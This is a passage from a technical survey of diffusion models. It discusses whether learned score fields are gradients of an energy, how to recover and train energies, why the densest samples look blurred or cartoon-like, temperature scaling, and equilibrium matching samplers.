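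This is correct, but almost any network would fail a test that requires the rotational part to be exactly zero. *On Gauge Freedom, Conservativity and Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Diffusion Models* (Horvat and Pfister, 2024) cites a 2019 result by Saremi that an unconstrained network can be exactly conservative only if the weights of its first hidden layer are parallel to those of its output layer, a condition no useful network satisfies. The size of the rotational part is therefore more informative than whether it exists. A raw loop integral is a poor measure of that size because it grows with the length of the path and the strength of the field.

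Vuong and colleagues tried to correct for this. They divided twice the loop integral by the integral of x's length along the path, and the result was still clearly different from zero. But at low noise the score is much longer than x, roughly 100 times longer when σ is 0.01. A loop integral equal to only 1% of the score's length times the path's length would then give a ratio of about 2, which looks like a severe failure.

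Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, used a measure that compares the field only with itself:

R = ‖J − Jᵀ‖² / (4‖J‖²)

Here Jᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian J, and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. R is the fraction of this sum that comes from the antisymmetric part of J. It is 0 for a gradient field and about ½ for a large matrix of random numbers, and rescaling the field does not change it.

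Tan and colleagues took their data from a standard physics model in which each site of a grid has one real number and a known formula gives the energy of the whole grid. On a 128×128 grid, the Jacobian has about 268 million entries, so they avoided computing them all by multiplying J and Jᵀ by random vectors, which gives an unbiased estimate of both sums. An untrained network had an R of about ½, and training reduced it to about 10⁻⁵. Since R compares squares, the antisymmetric part of the trained network's Jacobian was about 0.3% the size of the whole Jacobian. As a check, they ran the exact gradient of the known energy through the same procedure and got an R of about 10⁻¹⁵.

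So the trained field was very close to a gradient in this case, though still measurably different from one. R was largest at the lowest of the three noise levels tested, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the training loss giving low noise the least weight. Another possible reason is that, at high noise, the Jacobian of the score is close to −I/σ² whatever the data are, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix is symmetric and large compared with the part of the Jacobian that depends on the data, so it can make R small even if that part is quite asymmetric.

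Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory*, report a similar result for a two-dimensional problem, where a single number measures the rotation at each point. They found that the rotation was small but not zero. These physics data sets are smoother than photographs, and neither Tan and colleagues nor Vuong and colleagues report R for a large image model, so 10⁻⁵ may not apply to image generators in general.

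### Why the samples can still be right

Horvat and Pfister explain why a rotational part need not harm the samples. A sampler moves a whole cloud of points, and the density of the cloud changes only where more points arrive than leave. Suppose that the network's output is the true score plus an error r. The density stays correct at every noise level if

∇·(p r) = 0, or equivalently ∇·r + r·∇log p = 0

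This means that the extra motion brings as much probability into every small region as it takes out. Unlike the condition in the ordinary Helmholtz decomposition, this one weights r by the density p.

Such an error can be as large as the score itself. For two-dimensional data from a standard normal distribution, the score is −x/(1 + σ²). Adding a sideways vector of the same length, (−x₂, x₁)/(1 + σ²), at every point gives an error of that size, and R is ½, as for an untrained network. The probability flow ODE still produces the right distribution, because the added vector rotates every point by the same angle and rotation leaves this distribution unchanged. For example, a point that starts at (20.1, 0) with σ = 10 should end at (2.0, 0) but ends at (−1.34, 1.48), which is the same distance from the origin but 132 degrees farther around. Horvat and Pfister give a version for elliptical clouds,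 in which the points circulate along the ellipses of equal density.

They also prove that any field with a finite average squared length splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder that satisfies the weighted condition. The network samples correctly at every noise level if and only if the gradient part equals the true score. Being conservative is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for correct sampling, since the remainder need not be zero and a conservative network could output the gradient of the wrong energy.

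With this weighted split, the average squared error of the score is the sum of one term for the gradient part and one for the remainder. Training reduces both, although only the first affects the distribution of samples. Aarts and colleagues write the same sum for the ordinary Helmholtz decomposition, but in that decomposition the cross term between the two parts does not generally vanish when averaged over the data.

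Whether trained networks' errors are mostly harmless is an empirical question. Vuong and colleagues tested the weighted condition on their latent model. It failed for individual samples but seemed to hold on average over 256 of them, which they took as evidence that the errors do little damage. The average can't support that conclusion, because the condition would hold on average even if the errors ruined the samples. The quantity they averaged, multiplied by p, is ∇·(p r), which integrates to zero over the whole space for any well-behaved r.

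Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, provide better evidence. They prove a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the samples that depends only on the gradient part of the error. They estimate this part by training a second network to find the gradient field that best fits the error. On image data sets, the gradient part fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 during training, and most of the remaining error was rotational.

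They also compared the errors with sample quality on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The table gives the rank correlation between each error and a version of the Fréchet inception distance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

| Network size | Full error | Gradient part only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.76 million weights | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 3.92 million weights | 0.89 | 0.96 |
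| 6.27 million weights | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The gradient part predicts quality better at every size, but only slightly better for the largest network. A second network of limited size can also miss some of the gradient error, making the rotational share look larger than it is.

The theory assumes infinitely small steps. A straight step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle, so in the normal example a sampler with few steps would spread the points too widely. This error may be one reason experiments disagree. According to Horvat and Pfister, Wenliang and Moran found in 2022 that enforcing a conservative field could bring little improvement in samples, while Chao and colleagues found in 2023 that a non-conservative field can make them worse. Chao and colleagues suggested adding the penalty ‖J − Jᵀ‖ to the training loss, which pushes the network toward a gradient field without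 guaranteeing one.

According to Horvat and Pfister, a conservative field is clearly preferable when the field is used to estimate the local shape of the data, such as the number of independent directions in which an image can vary. A rotational part can make these estimates wrong even when it has no effect on the samples.

### One network, several energies

Even a non-conservative model has an energy, −log p, if its sampler's outputs have a density p. In the example with the sideways vectors, the outputs follow a standard normal distribution, so this energy is ‖x‖²/2 up to a constant. But the update field is not the gradient of this energy. At zero noise, the energy falls most steeply toward the origin, and the network's vectors point 45 degrees away from that direction.

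Even a conservative network can have more than one energy if its score is inaccurate. Suppose that the data are N(0, 1) and the network's score is 10% too weak at every noise level, so that s = −0.9x/(1 + σ²). In one dimension this is certainly a gradient. Starting from N(0, 101) at σ = 10 and taking very small steps, we get:

| Source of the energy | Distribution it describes |
|---|---|
| The data | normal, variance 1 |
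| Integrating the network's score at σ = 0 | normal, variance 1.11 |
| Samples from the reverse SDE | normal, variance 1.24 |
| Samples from the probability flow ODE | normal, variance 1.59 |

All four energies agree when the score is perfect. Here, the same network gives three different energies, none of which matches the energy of the data. The reverse SDE comes closer to the data than the ODE because its fresh noise and stronger pull partly correct earlier errors. Tan and colleagues also found in practice that the reverse SDE reproduced their two-point correlations more closely than the ODE did.

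This limits what "the model's learned energy" can mean. The energy that describes the model's outputs depends on both the network and the sampler, so replacing the sampler changes it even if the weights stay the same. An energy can be recovered from the network alone only if the network's field is conservative, and that energy might not describe the outputs.

### Computing the density along the ODE

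For the ODE, one can compute the density of the outputs at any chosen image. The method works because the ODE is reversible. Start from the image x0, run the ODE upward from σ = 0 to the highest noise level, and call the end point x_max. The density there is a known Gaussian. On the way, the ODE stretches or squeezes the space around the moving point, and the density has to change to compensate. Adding up these changes gives

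log p(x0) = log p(x_max; σ_max) − ∫ σ ∇·s dσ

where the integral runs from 0 to σ_max along the path. For N(0, 1) with a perfect score, a start at 2.0 leads to 20.1 at σ = 10, where the log-density is −5.23. The integral is −2.31. The result is −2.92, which is the correct log-density of N(0, 1) at 2.0.

This calculation does not require s to be a gradient. In the two-dimensional example, the sideways vectors have zero divergence, so they change the path but not the result. We can therefore compute an energy for an ordinary trained network without retraining it, and this energy describes what the ODE sampler actually generates.

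This method takes a lot of computation. The divergence ∇·s is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian J, which has 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. Horvat and Pfister describe the standard shortcut, which is to draw a random vector ε and compute εᵀJε. The average over many draws is the divergence, but a single draw gives a noisy estimate. The solver needs such an estimate at every step of the path, so finding the energy of one image takes about as many calls to the network as generating one, with extra computation at each call. Tan and colleagues considered evaluating their sampler by its exact densities, but point out that this would almost always take far more computation than their own measure.

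Ordinary sampling requires only s, so the sampler never computes this energy.

### Networks that output an energy

Alternatively, the network can output a scalar energy E(x, σ), and differentiating it with respect to x gives the score. The score field is then conservative by construction. An energy also permits operations that a score alone doesn't, such as combining several models into one or accepting and rejecting moves by comparing energies.

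In 2021, Salimans and Ho trained image diffusion models with the network's output constrained to be the gradient of an energy. Horvat and Pfister report that image quality was similar to that of an unconstrained network, but that the constrained network needed an additional backward pass to compute the gradient. Many researchers concluded that they could leave the constraint out.

Researchers have several ways to turn an image network into an energy. Aarts and colleagues use E = ½‖v(x, σ)‖², where v is the output of an ordinary network, so the energy can't be negative. They recovered the two-peaked density of their two-dimensional problem and then used the learned energy in a conventional simulation. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) defines the energy as half the inner product of x with the output of a standard image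 network, so it can keep an architecture that already denoises well.

An energy trained only through its gradient can have the right shape within each cluster of data but the wrong relative height between clusters. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) call this mode blindness in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*.

The two-point data set shows how this happens. The energies near −1 and +1 should be equal if the two points are equally common, but if −1 is nine times as common, the energy near +1 should be higher by log 9, or 2.2 nats. At σ = 0.2, though, the perfect denoisers for these two cases differ by more than 0.001 only within about 0.2 of the midpoint. About 3 noisy points in 100,000 fall there, so the denoising loss at this noise level hardly penalizes a network that gets the energy difference wrong.

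At σ = 2, the difference is easy to detect because the denoisers output 0 and −0.8 at x = 0. A sampler passes through high noise first, so it can produce the two points in the right proportions. But the usual loss doesn't connect the energy's height at high noise with its height at low noise. A model can therefore generate good samples and still have a badly wrong energy at the noise level that matters most.

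Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, measured the error in a learned energy on data with a known density. The data came from a mixture of 100 narrow Gaussians in 784 dimensions, each centered on an MNIST image. The average of −log p for this mixture is about −688 nats. An energy trained by score matching alone gave −536 nats, even though training covered many noise levels.

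### Matching the noise derivative too

Dual score matching, which Guth and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the missing connection. It trains the energy to have the right derivative with respect to the noise level as well as the right gradient with respect to x. If E is exactly −log p and n is the number of dimensions, the derivative is

∂E/∂(σ²) = average of [ n/(2σ²) − ‖x − x0‖²/(2σ⁴) ], given x

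The average is over the clean images x0 that could have produced x. During training, the program has x0 because it made x by adding noise to x0. The bracketed expression can therefore be used as a regression target, just as the clean image is in ordinary denoising.

With both derivatives, we can compare the energies of the two clusters without crossing the empty region between them. We start near −1 at low noise, raise the noise until the valleys merge, move across to near +1, and lower the noise again. Noisy data are plentiful along the whole route. The noise derivative gives the change in energy as the noise rises and falls, and the score gives the change as we move across. On the MNIST mixture, Yu and colleagues found that dual score matching gave an average of −684 nats, about 4 nats from the true value.

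The method also determines the constant that score matching leaves unknown. At very high noise, the density is nearly Gaussian, so its normalizing constant can be computed from a formula. The derivative with respect to noise level makes the same correction valid at every other level. After training, a single evaluation of the network gives an estimate of log p(x), without following a path.

Zilberstein and colleagues extended dual score matching to noise that affects different parts of an image differently. Filling in a missing region then becomes ordinary denoising with enormous noise in that region. On 64×64 images, they compared their energy model with existing restoration methods, implementing all of them with the same base network. Lower Fréchet inception distances are better:

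| Task | Energy model | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in, CelebA faces | 34.57 | 36.76 |
| Deblurring, CelebA faces | 41.87 | 43.01 |
| Filling in, ImageNet | 47.54 | 54.07 |
| Deblurring, ImageNet | 44.82 | 59.09 |

A competing method, RED-Diff, had lower pixel-by-pixel error on all four tasks, so the energy model was not best on every measure. The results also cover only restoration, not generation from pure noise. Still, they are good evidence that requiring an energy doesn't have to reduce image quality.

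Access to the energy brought a small further gain. Zilberstein and colleagues added Langevin steps and accepted or rejected each one by comparing energies. Eight such steps lowered a perceptual measure of error on faces from 0.093 to 0.089, whereas eight steps without this test left it at 0.093.

The main disadvantage is training time, because the program has to differentiate the network to get the score and then differentiate the result to update the weights. In the MNIST mixture experiment, a training step took 0.70 seconds with dual score matching and 0.36 seconds with Yu and colleagues' own method, which avoids the double differentiation. Their method trains a classifier built from the energies to tell apart pairs of noisy points and noise levels. OuYang and colleagues instead train a classifier to identify the noise level of a single noisy point, and they combine this with ordinary score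 matching.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that training by classification can recover the energy more accurately than its gradient, and their best results add a denoising loss. Scale also remains a constraint. Wedenig and Peharz (2026), in *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling*, use an energy for their low-dimensional experiments but an unconstrained score for images because it scales better.

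Learned energies for photographs also differ. A common measure is the average of −log₂ p per pixel value, in bits, where lower is better if the density is correctly normalized. On 64×64 ImageNet pictures, Yu and colleagues report 3.36 bits for dual score matching and 2.94 for their method, each from a single network evaluation. A flow model, whose density requires integration along an ODE, scored 3.31. Each picture has 12,288 pixel values, so the two single-evaluation energies differ by about 5,200 bits per picture on average.

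The normalizing constants of both energies are estimates, and errors in them could explain part of this gap. An error in the constant shifts the energy of every picture by the same amount. It would make a comparison between models unreliable, but it would not change the order of the pictures by energy or the location of the minimum.

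## What lies at the minimum of the recovered energy?

A sampler that reaches lower energies can produce worse images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built such a sampler in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* and ran it on trained models. Its images had far higher density, and so lower energy, than ordinary samples, but they were blank, blurred or cartoon-like. If sampling were an imperfect kind of minimization, the lower-energy images should have been better.

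### A sampler that seeks high density

Karczewski and colleagues first needed the log-density of each sample. The ODE calculation supplies it, but needs derivatives of the score. They proved that the reverse SDE can keep a running total from the score alone, starting from the known density of pure noise. In the notation of the step rules, each step adds

½v‖s‖² + √v s·z

to log p. The log-density changes because the point moves and because the landscape changes with σ. Both contributions contain second derivatives of log p, and these cancel. In the N(0, 1) example, the steps raise the log-density from −5.2 to −1.4 on average.

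With a trained network, the total is too high on average, and the excess grows with the squared error of the score. The total still ranks images well. On 512 samples from each of two CIFAR-10 models, it correlated at 0.996 and 0.999 with the log-density computed along the ODE.

The high-density sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level. It then stops adding noise but keeps the reverse SDE's full score term. For Gaussian data, it ends at the most probable clean image given the noisy one, as the noiseless run from 20.1 to 0.2 did. For other data, the result only approximates that image. Karczewski and colleagues also derived an equation that follows the exact mode, but on CIFAR-10 each of its steps would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as evaluating the score. The equation also fails when the exact mode jumps, which can happen as the noise falls.

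The approximation was tested on noisy CIFAR-10 images at several noise levels, against 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image. At every level, none of the 512 had a higher likelihood than the approximation's output. Likelihood here means the density of the clean image given the noisy one, so the test compares different ways of denoising the same image. A second comparison used the density of the clean image alone. The table gives the average −log₂ p per pixel value, which can be negative because a density can exceed one.

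| Model | Ordinary sampler | Noise dropped late | Noise dropped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 2.65 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.10 | −2.74 |
| FFHQ faces, 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 | −2.58 |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 | −0.66 |

Ordinary sampling stops very far from the minimum. The largest gap on CIFAR-10 is 4.2 bits for each of 3,072 values, which is a density ratio of about 10^3,900.

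The new sampler probably also misses the minimum. An exact search should usually reach higher densities from a noisier starting image, because that image constrains the result less. On faces and churches, however, dropping the noise earlier led to lower densities than dropping it late. The experiment shows that much lower energies exist, but it doesn't find the lowest.

Dropping the noise at a high level gave blank images, at a moderate level cartoon-like drawings, and at a low level blurred pictures. The training sets contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model that works on compressed codes, also produced cartoon-like and blurred images, even though every prompt began with "A photo of".

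### Why smooth images are dense

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred real photographs instead of generating images with the sampler. They used face images from the FFHQ-256 test set and seven blur strengths from 0 (no blur) to 50, with 192 images at each strength. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, the model's log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with the image's information content, measured by file size after PNG compression.

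Blurring could account for much of that correlation, because heavy blur both shrinks the file and raises the density. *Devil is in the Details*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), measures the relation on a larger ImageNet model. It reports a correlation of at most 84%, which is still strong, with the density taken at an intermediate noise level.

A simple calculation explains the direction of the effect. Suppose the fine detail in a picture consists of n independent numbers, each normally distributed around zero. Blurring the picture roughly sets them all to zero, which lowers the energy by n/2 nats on average, however faint the detail is. With n = 2,000, the smooth picture has about e^1000, or 10^434, times the probability density of the detailed one.

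The recovered energies might be wrong for blurred faces, since nobody trained the networks on them. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) provide a partial check in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained two energy networks on separate halves of ImageNet, and with 100,000 images each, the two gave almost the same log-density to every training image. The real photographs with the highest density showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest were full of fine texture. A plain gray image had a higher density than all of their example photographs, and uniform noise had a lower density than any of them. The two networks could still share a bias, and their agreement covers photographs rather than cartoons or blurs. But the preference for simple images clearly extends to the kind of photographs the networks were trained on.

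Whether the networks assign the correct energy to blank images makes little difference to the optimization reading. If they do, the data's own energy favors blank images over photographs. If they don't, the learned energy has a bad minimum, and ordinary sampling produces good pictures only because it doesn't reach that minimum.

### Typicality

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we flip it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is all heads. It is about 10^70 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence, because there are about 10^291 sequences with 600 heads and only one with all heads.

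Information theory calls the sequences that do turn up typical. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, a 2019 paper on spotting unusual data, gives the usual definition. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) counts a sequence of N independent draws as typical if

H − ε ≤ average of −log p over the draws ≤ H + ε

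where H is the entropy, the expected value of −log p, and ε is a small tolerance. As N grows, the probability of drawing a typical sequence approaches one. For the coin, H is 0.97 bits per flip. The all-heads sequence has only 0.74, so it is not typical at any tolerance below 0.23.

In a continuous example, nearly all samples from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell away from the mode. *Bayesian inference* (2024) concludes more generally that random draws in high dimensions are unlikely to resemble the mode.

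But pixels are not independent like the coin flips, and photographs do not all have nearly the same energy. Guth and colleagues computed the log-density of 50,000 ImageNet test images, in grayscale at 64×64, and found that the highest density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. Images at both extremes can occur in one data set only if the volume of image space at each density almost exactly offsets the density, and there are vastly more ways to fill a frame with texture than to leave it nearly blank.

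So strict typicality is wrong for photographs, and high density alone doesn't make a picture bad, even though the cartoon experiment might suggest it does. A photograph of an object on a white background can be good, though a street scene needs its detail. The ImageNet photographs span about 11 bits per pixel, while the high-density sampler moved its ImageNet samples by 5 to 6 bits per value. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two models differ and one uses color, but some ordinary photographs may well be as dense as the cartoons.

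The volume argument from the Gaussian shell still holds. The densest point can lie in a region so small that, in practice, no sample falls there.

### The minimum depends on the coordinates

Storing Gaussian values as exponentials moved their mode, and common image encodings can have the same effect. Suppose the brightness b of a pixel is equally likely to take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its density is flat, so every brightness has the same energy. If we store √b instead, which is close to what ordinary image files do, the density of the stored value y is 2y, so white has the highest density and the lowest energy. If we store b², the density is 1/(2√y), and black has the lowest energy.

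The general rule for an invertible re-expression y = f(x) is

E(y) = E(x) + log |det ∂y/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x, and stretching raises the energy.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that under weak assumptions, any given distribution has an invertible map that makes it uniform, so that every point is a minimum of the energy. They also construct maps that give each point any chosen density level, including maps that reverse the original order of densities.

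One of their examples rewrites a standard Gaussian in terms of a radius and angles. With 3,072 dimensions, this moves the minimum from the origin to a radius of √3071, or about 55, which is close to the radius of typical samples. But the point at the new minimum is still unlike almost any random draw, because its first 3,070 coordinates are zero and the last two supply the whole length.

Typicality also depends on the coordinates, since every point counts as typical in the uniform version. Only the probabilities of sets of images stay the same when the coordinates change, and these are what a sampler has to reproduce.

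A trained model has fixed coordinates, so its energy has a definite minimum, but that minimum depends on the encoding as well as the data. Still, the preference for smooth images doesn't seem to be an accident of one encoding, because it appears both in pixels and in Stable Diffusion's compressed codes.

### Lower temperatures

Practitioners often improve results by pushing samplers toward higher density, usually by lowering the temperature. Dividing the energy by a temperature T replaces the density p with p^(1/T), rescaled to total one. At T = ½, N(0, 1) becomes N(0, ½), and two clusters of the same shape weighted 9 to 1 become weighted 81 to 1. As T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at the mode.

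Sampling exactly from p^(1/T) is difficult, because adding noise to p^(1/T) is not the same as raising the noisy density to the power 1/T. A popular shortcut is to reduce the fresh noise in the reverse SDE by a constant factor. For N(0, 1) data and a start at σ = 10, halving the variance of that noise gives samples with a variance of 0.505, close to the correct 0.5. The shortcut fails when the data has several clusters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models*, found that it moved samples toward the central clusters and lost the outer ones.

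They multiply the score by a factor that changes with the noise. For clusters with a variance of 1, the factor is

(1 + σ²) / (1/k + σ²)

The factor is close to 1 at high noise, when the sampler determines which cluster a point will join, and approaches k as the noise vanishes. This divides each cluster's variance by k but leaves the cluster weights unchanged, so the temperature changes only locally. The distribution sharpens if k is above 1 and flattens if k is below 1.

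| Task | k | Measure | Ordinary | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from text, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.93 | Fréchet inception distance | 24.77 | 22.81 |
| Depth from a photograph | above 1 | relative error | 7.1% | 6.68% |
| Orientation of an object | 7 | mean error in degrees | 0.444 | 0.356 |
| Robot manipulation | 1.25 | success rate | 81.7% | 82.8% |

Image generation, the task closest to these models' original purpose, worked best with a distribution slightly flatter than the learned one. The same setting also helped two other image models. Some of the benefit may come from counteracting the classifier-free guidance that Xu and colleagues used alongside their method, since guidance makes samples less varied.

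Sharpening helped with depth and orientation mainly because it reduced the variance of the model's answers, which has little to do with low energy as a goal. Each photograph has one true depth map, and an answer's score is its distance from the truth. Suppose the truth is a random draw from a distribution with variance V, and the model samples independently from the same distribution. The expected squared error is then 2V, half from the truth and half from the sample. Dividing the sample's variance by k reduces the error to V + V/k. The best single answer is the mean, which for a Gaussian is also the mode. The squared error comes from the task rather than from the model, and sharpening reduces it by making the model sample less faithfully from the distribution it learned.

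### Removing outliers

Guidance, which adds a term to the score, also improves images. Karczewski and colleagues began their work in response to one explanation for this, given in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024). The paper observes that a network of limited capacity gives too much weight to improbable regions, so some samples land where there are hardly any data. Its remedy, autoguidance, steers the sampler away from the predictions of a weaker version of the same model, on the assumption that the weaker version makes the same errors more strongly.

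In one test, researchers deliberately corrupted a good model and guided it with a more corrupted copy. At the best setting, this autoguidance repaired the damage, returning the Fréchet inception distance to the original model's 2.55, but did not improve on it. A two-dimensional experiment in *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) also distinguishes repairing errors from concentrating samples. Unguided sampling left outliers, and classifier-free guidance removed them but severely reduced diversity. Autoguidance concentrated the samples on high-probability regions while keeping their variety.

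Low density can also cause problems earlier, during sampling. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (2026) started sampling from noisy points midway between clusters in an artificial task. Once the noise was low enough for the clusters to separate, the density at these points fell by many orders of magnitude, and the model rarely recovered. Few such points appear in training, so the denoiser's output there is unreliable.

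These results are good evidence that trained models produce too many samples in low-density regions and that removing them helps. They don't support moving samples all the way to the energy minimum. A perfect sampler would produce outliers as often as they occur in the data, so removing more than the excess would make a trained model's distribution worse.

### Choosing the density

Density can also be treated as a setting. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski and colleagues change the ODE as little as possible while making the log-density follow a chosen course. In practice they multiply the score by

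1 + √(2n) · Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σs‖²

where n is the number of dimensions, q is the desired quantile of log-density, and Φ⁻¹ converts a quantile into standard deviations of a normal distribution. At high noise, ‖σs‖² is about n. For a CIFAR-10 image, aiming at the 99th percentile then means strengthening the score by only 6%.

Higher density settings gave smoother pictures and lower ones gave more detail, while the subject stayed largely the same. Pushing the density too far in either direction moves the sample outside the region where the network works, so the output is nonsense. The right range also depends on the subject, because the ImageNet classes for foxes and whistles have clearly different log-density distributions.

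Shrinking the starting noise has a similar effect. Shrinking it isn't guaranteed to raise the density, but a local test indicated that it would for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those tested in a larger ImageNet model.

Several recent methods deliberately steer samples toward lower density. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) queries the network at noise level √γ·σ instead of σ and multiplies the predicted noise by √γ. For N(0, 1) data, this gives exactly N(0, 1/γ), so a γ below 1 spreads the samples out. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) flattens the model's density and uses a separate reward to determine which of the rarer samples are desirable. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) looks for rare images within a single ImageNet class. Pushing toward lower density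 made the images more varied up to a threshold, beyond which both variety and quality fell.

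## Which denoising models sample by descending a learned energy?

Some newer denoising models have a single energy landscape for the whole sampling process. Their samplers take gradient-descent steps on it and can stop when the gradient is small. An ordinary diffusion sampler instead uses a different landscape at each noise level and stops at the end of its noise schedule. If any denoising model optimizes a learned energy while it generates, it should be one of the single-landscape models.

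### Equilibrium matching

Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, made two changes to a flow model. Training starts as usual, by mixing a clean image x0 with Gaussian noise ε:

x = γx0 + (1 − γ)ε

Here γ is a random number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (a clean image). An ordinary flow model receives both x and γ and predicts x0 − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. Wang and Du give the network only x, and they train its output G(x) to match

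c(γ) · (ε − x0)

The factor c equals 4 until γ reaches 0.8 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at γ = 1, so the target shrinks to zero at clean images. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats

x ← x − η·G(x)

with a step size η. G does not depend on the step number or on a noise level. If G is the gradient of some energy, this is plain gradient descent on that energy.

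The two changes help only in combination. Wang and Du trained a mid-sized model in all four versions and measured the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better):

| Target | Network receives γ | Network does not receive γ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant length | 36.68 | 40.81 |
| Shrinks to zero at the data | 41.89 | 32.85 |

Wang and Du's largest model scored 1.90 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels using gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a standard way to speed up optimizers. A flow model with the same architecture scored 2.06. Plain gradient descent and an ODE solver both scored 1.93 on Wang and Du's network. This tie is expected, because they show that for a fixed field the simplest ODE solver and gradient descent make the same update. Whether a sampler is called gradient descent or an ODE solver is therefore not evidence for or against the model descending a learned energy.

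Other results look more like optimization. Equilibrium matching gave good images at every step size tested, whereas the flow model with 250 steps works only at a step size of 1/250, and small changes ruin its images. Equilibrium matching can also stop early. When Wang and Du ended each run once the length of G(x) fell below a threshold, the mid-sized model used 40% of the usual computation and its score worsened only from 32.85 to 33.79.

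### The path is still the ODE's

Both results can be explained without an energy. In high dimensions, one can usually estimate the noise level from the noisy image alone, because the image's distance from the thin surface of clean images is nearly proportional to the noise level, as in Permenter and Yuan's account. Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026), in *The Geometry of Noise*, tested this on data from two concentric circles placed in spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. Networks without access to the noise level produced diffuse, noisy samples in 2 dimensions and clean circles in 128.

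If the estimate is exact, −G(x) is c times the flow model's velocity at that noise level, so the sampler follows the same path as the flow ODE and differs only in speed. At the default step size of 0.003, γ should reach 0.8 after about 67 steps. Each later step removes 6% of the remaining noise, so about two parts in a million are left by step 250. In *Give Me a Brake!*, Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026) trained models with the same settings and found that the length of the field began to fall near step 70 of sampling.

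This explains why equilibrium matching tolerates changes in step size and how a descent method can produce varied images in roughly the right proportions. A flow model moves at full speed until the end, so its steps must add up to exactly the right total. Equilibrium matching slows down as it approaches an image, so extra steps change almost nothing, and even half the default step size should leave only about 0.6% noise. The images vary because the starting noise determines which one the sampler reaches, as it does for the probability flow ODE.

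The noise level cannot be estimated when the data are standard normal, because mixing them with Gaussian noise in the proportions γ and 1 − γ gives the same distribution as swapping the proportions, in any number of dimensions. For a version of the target in which c = 1 − γ, Querol and colleagues calculate that the ideal G(x) is a positive multiple of x, so descent takes every starting point to 0. The starting noise already has the same distribution as the data, and every step makes the match worse. An equilibrium-matching model run to convergence on these data would therefore be useless as a generator, even though it would be a true optimizer.

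### Testing the field for rotation

Like the score, G can be a gradient only if its Jacobian is symmetric. Wang and Du estimated the Jacobian's asymmetry at five noise levels, using 64 points and 256 pairs of probe vectors at each level. The values ranged from 0.00026 to 0.00036, and they concluded that G is approximately conservative.

Such small numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the overall magnitude of the Jacobian. Multiplying the training target by 10 would multiply the raw asymmetry by 10 without making the field any less of a gradient. The number of dimensions also matters. The model works on compressed images of 4,096 numbers. Suppose we group these into pairs and rotate each pair at unit speed. This field is pure rotation, as far from a gradient as a field can be, but the average absolute entry of its Jacobian is only 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. A normalized measure, such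 as the ratio R that Tan and colleagues used for their physics models, would distinguish this field from a gradient.

Wang and Du also trained networks that output an energy and derived the field from its gradient, which makes the field exactly conservative. In a small model, the best such network trained from scratch had a Fréchet inception distance of 73.40, against 57.54 for the unconstrained network. Starting from the unconstrained network's weights improved the energy version to 63.93. Wang and Du attribute the gap to the numerical difficulty of training through second derivatives. Querol and colleagues attribute it instead to the ideal field not being a gradient.

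### An infinitely deep well

Before turning to that explanation, it helps to know which energy a network without a noise level could be descending. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues propose the marginal energy. It treats the noise level as random and averages over it:

E_marg(x) = −log [ average of p(x; σ) over noise levels σ ]

The marginal energy is one fixed landscape, but near the data, gradient descent with any fixed step size would far overshoot. The simplest example is a data set of one image in n dimensions, with noise levels spread evenly upward from 0. At a small distance r from the image, the marginal energy is (n − 1)·log r plus a constant, so it goes to minus infinity at the image, and its gradient has length (n − 1)/r. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, that length is 3,071 at a distance of 1 and 307,100 at a distance of 0.01.

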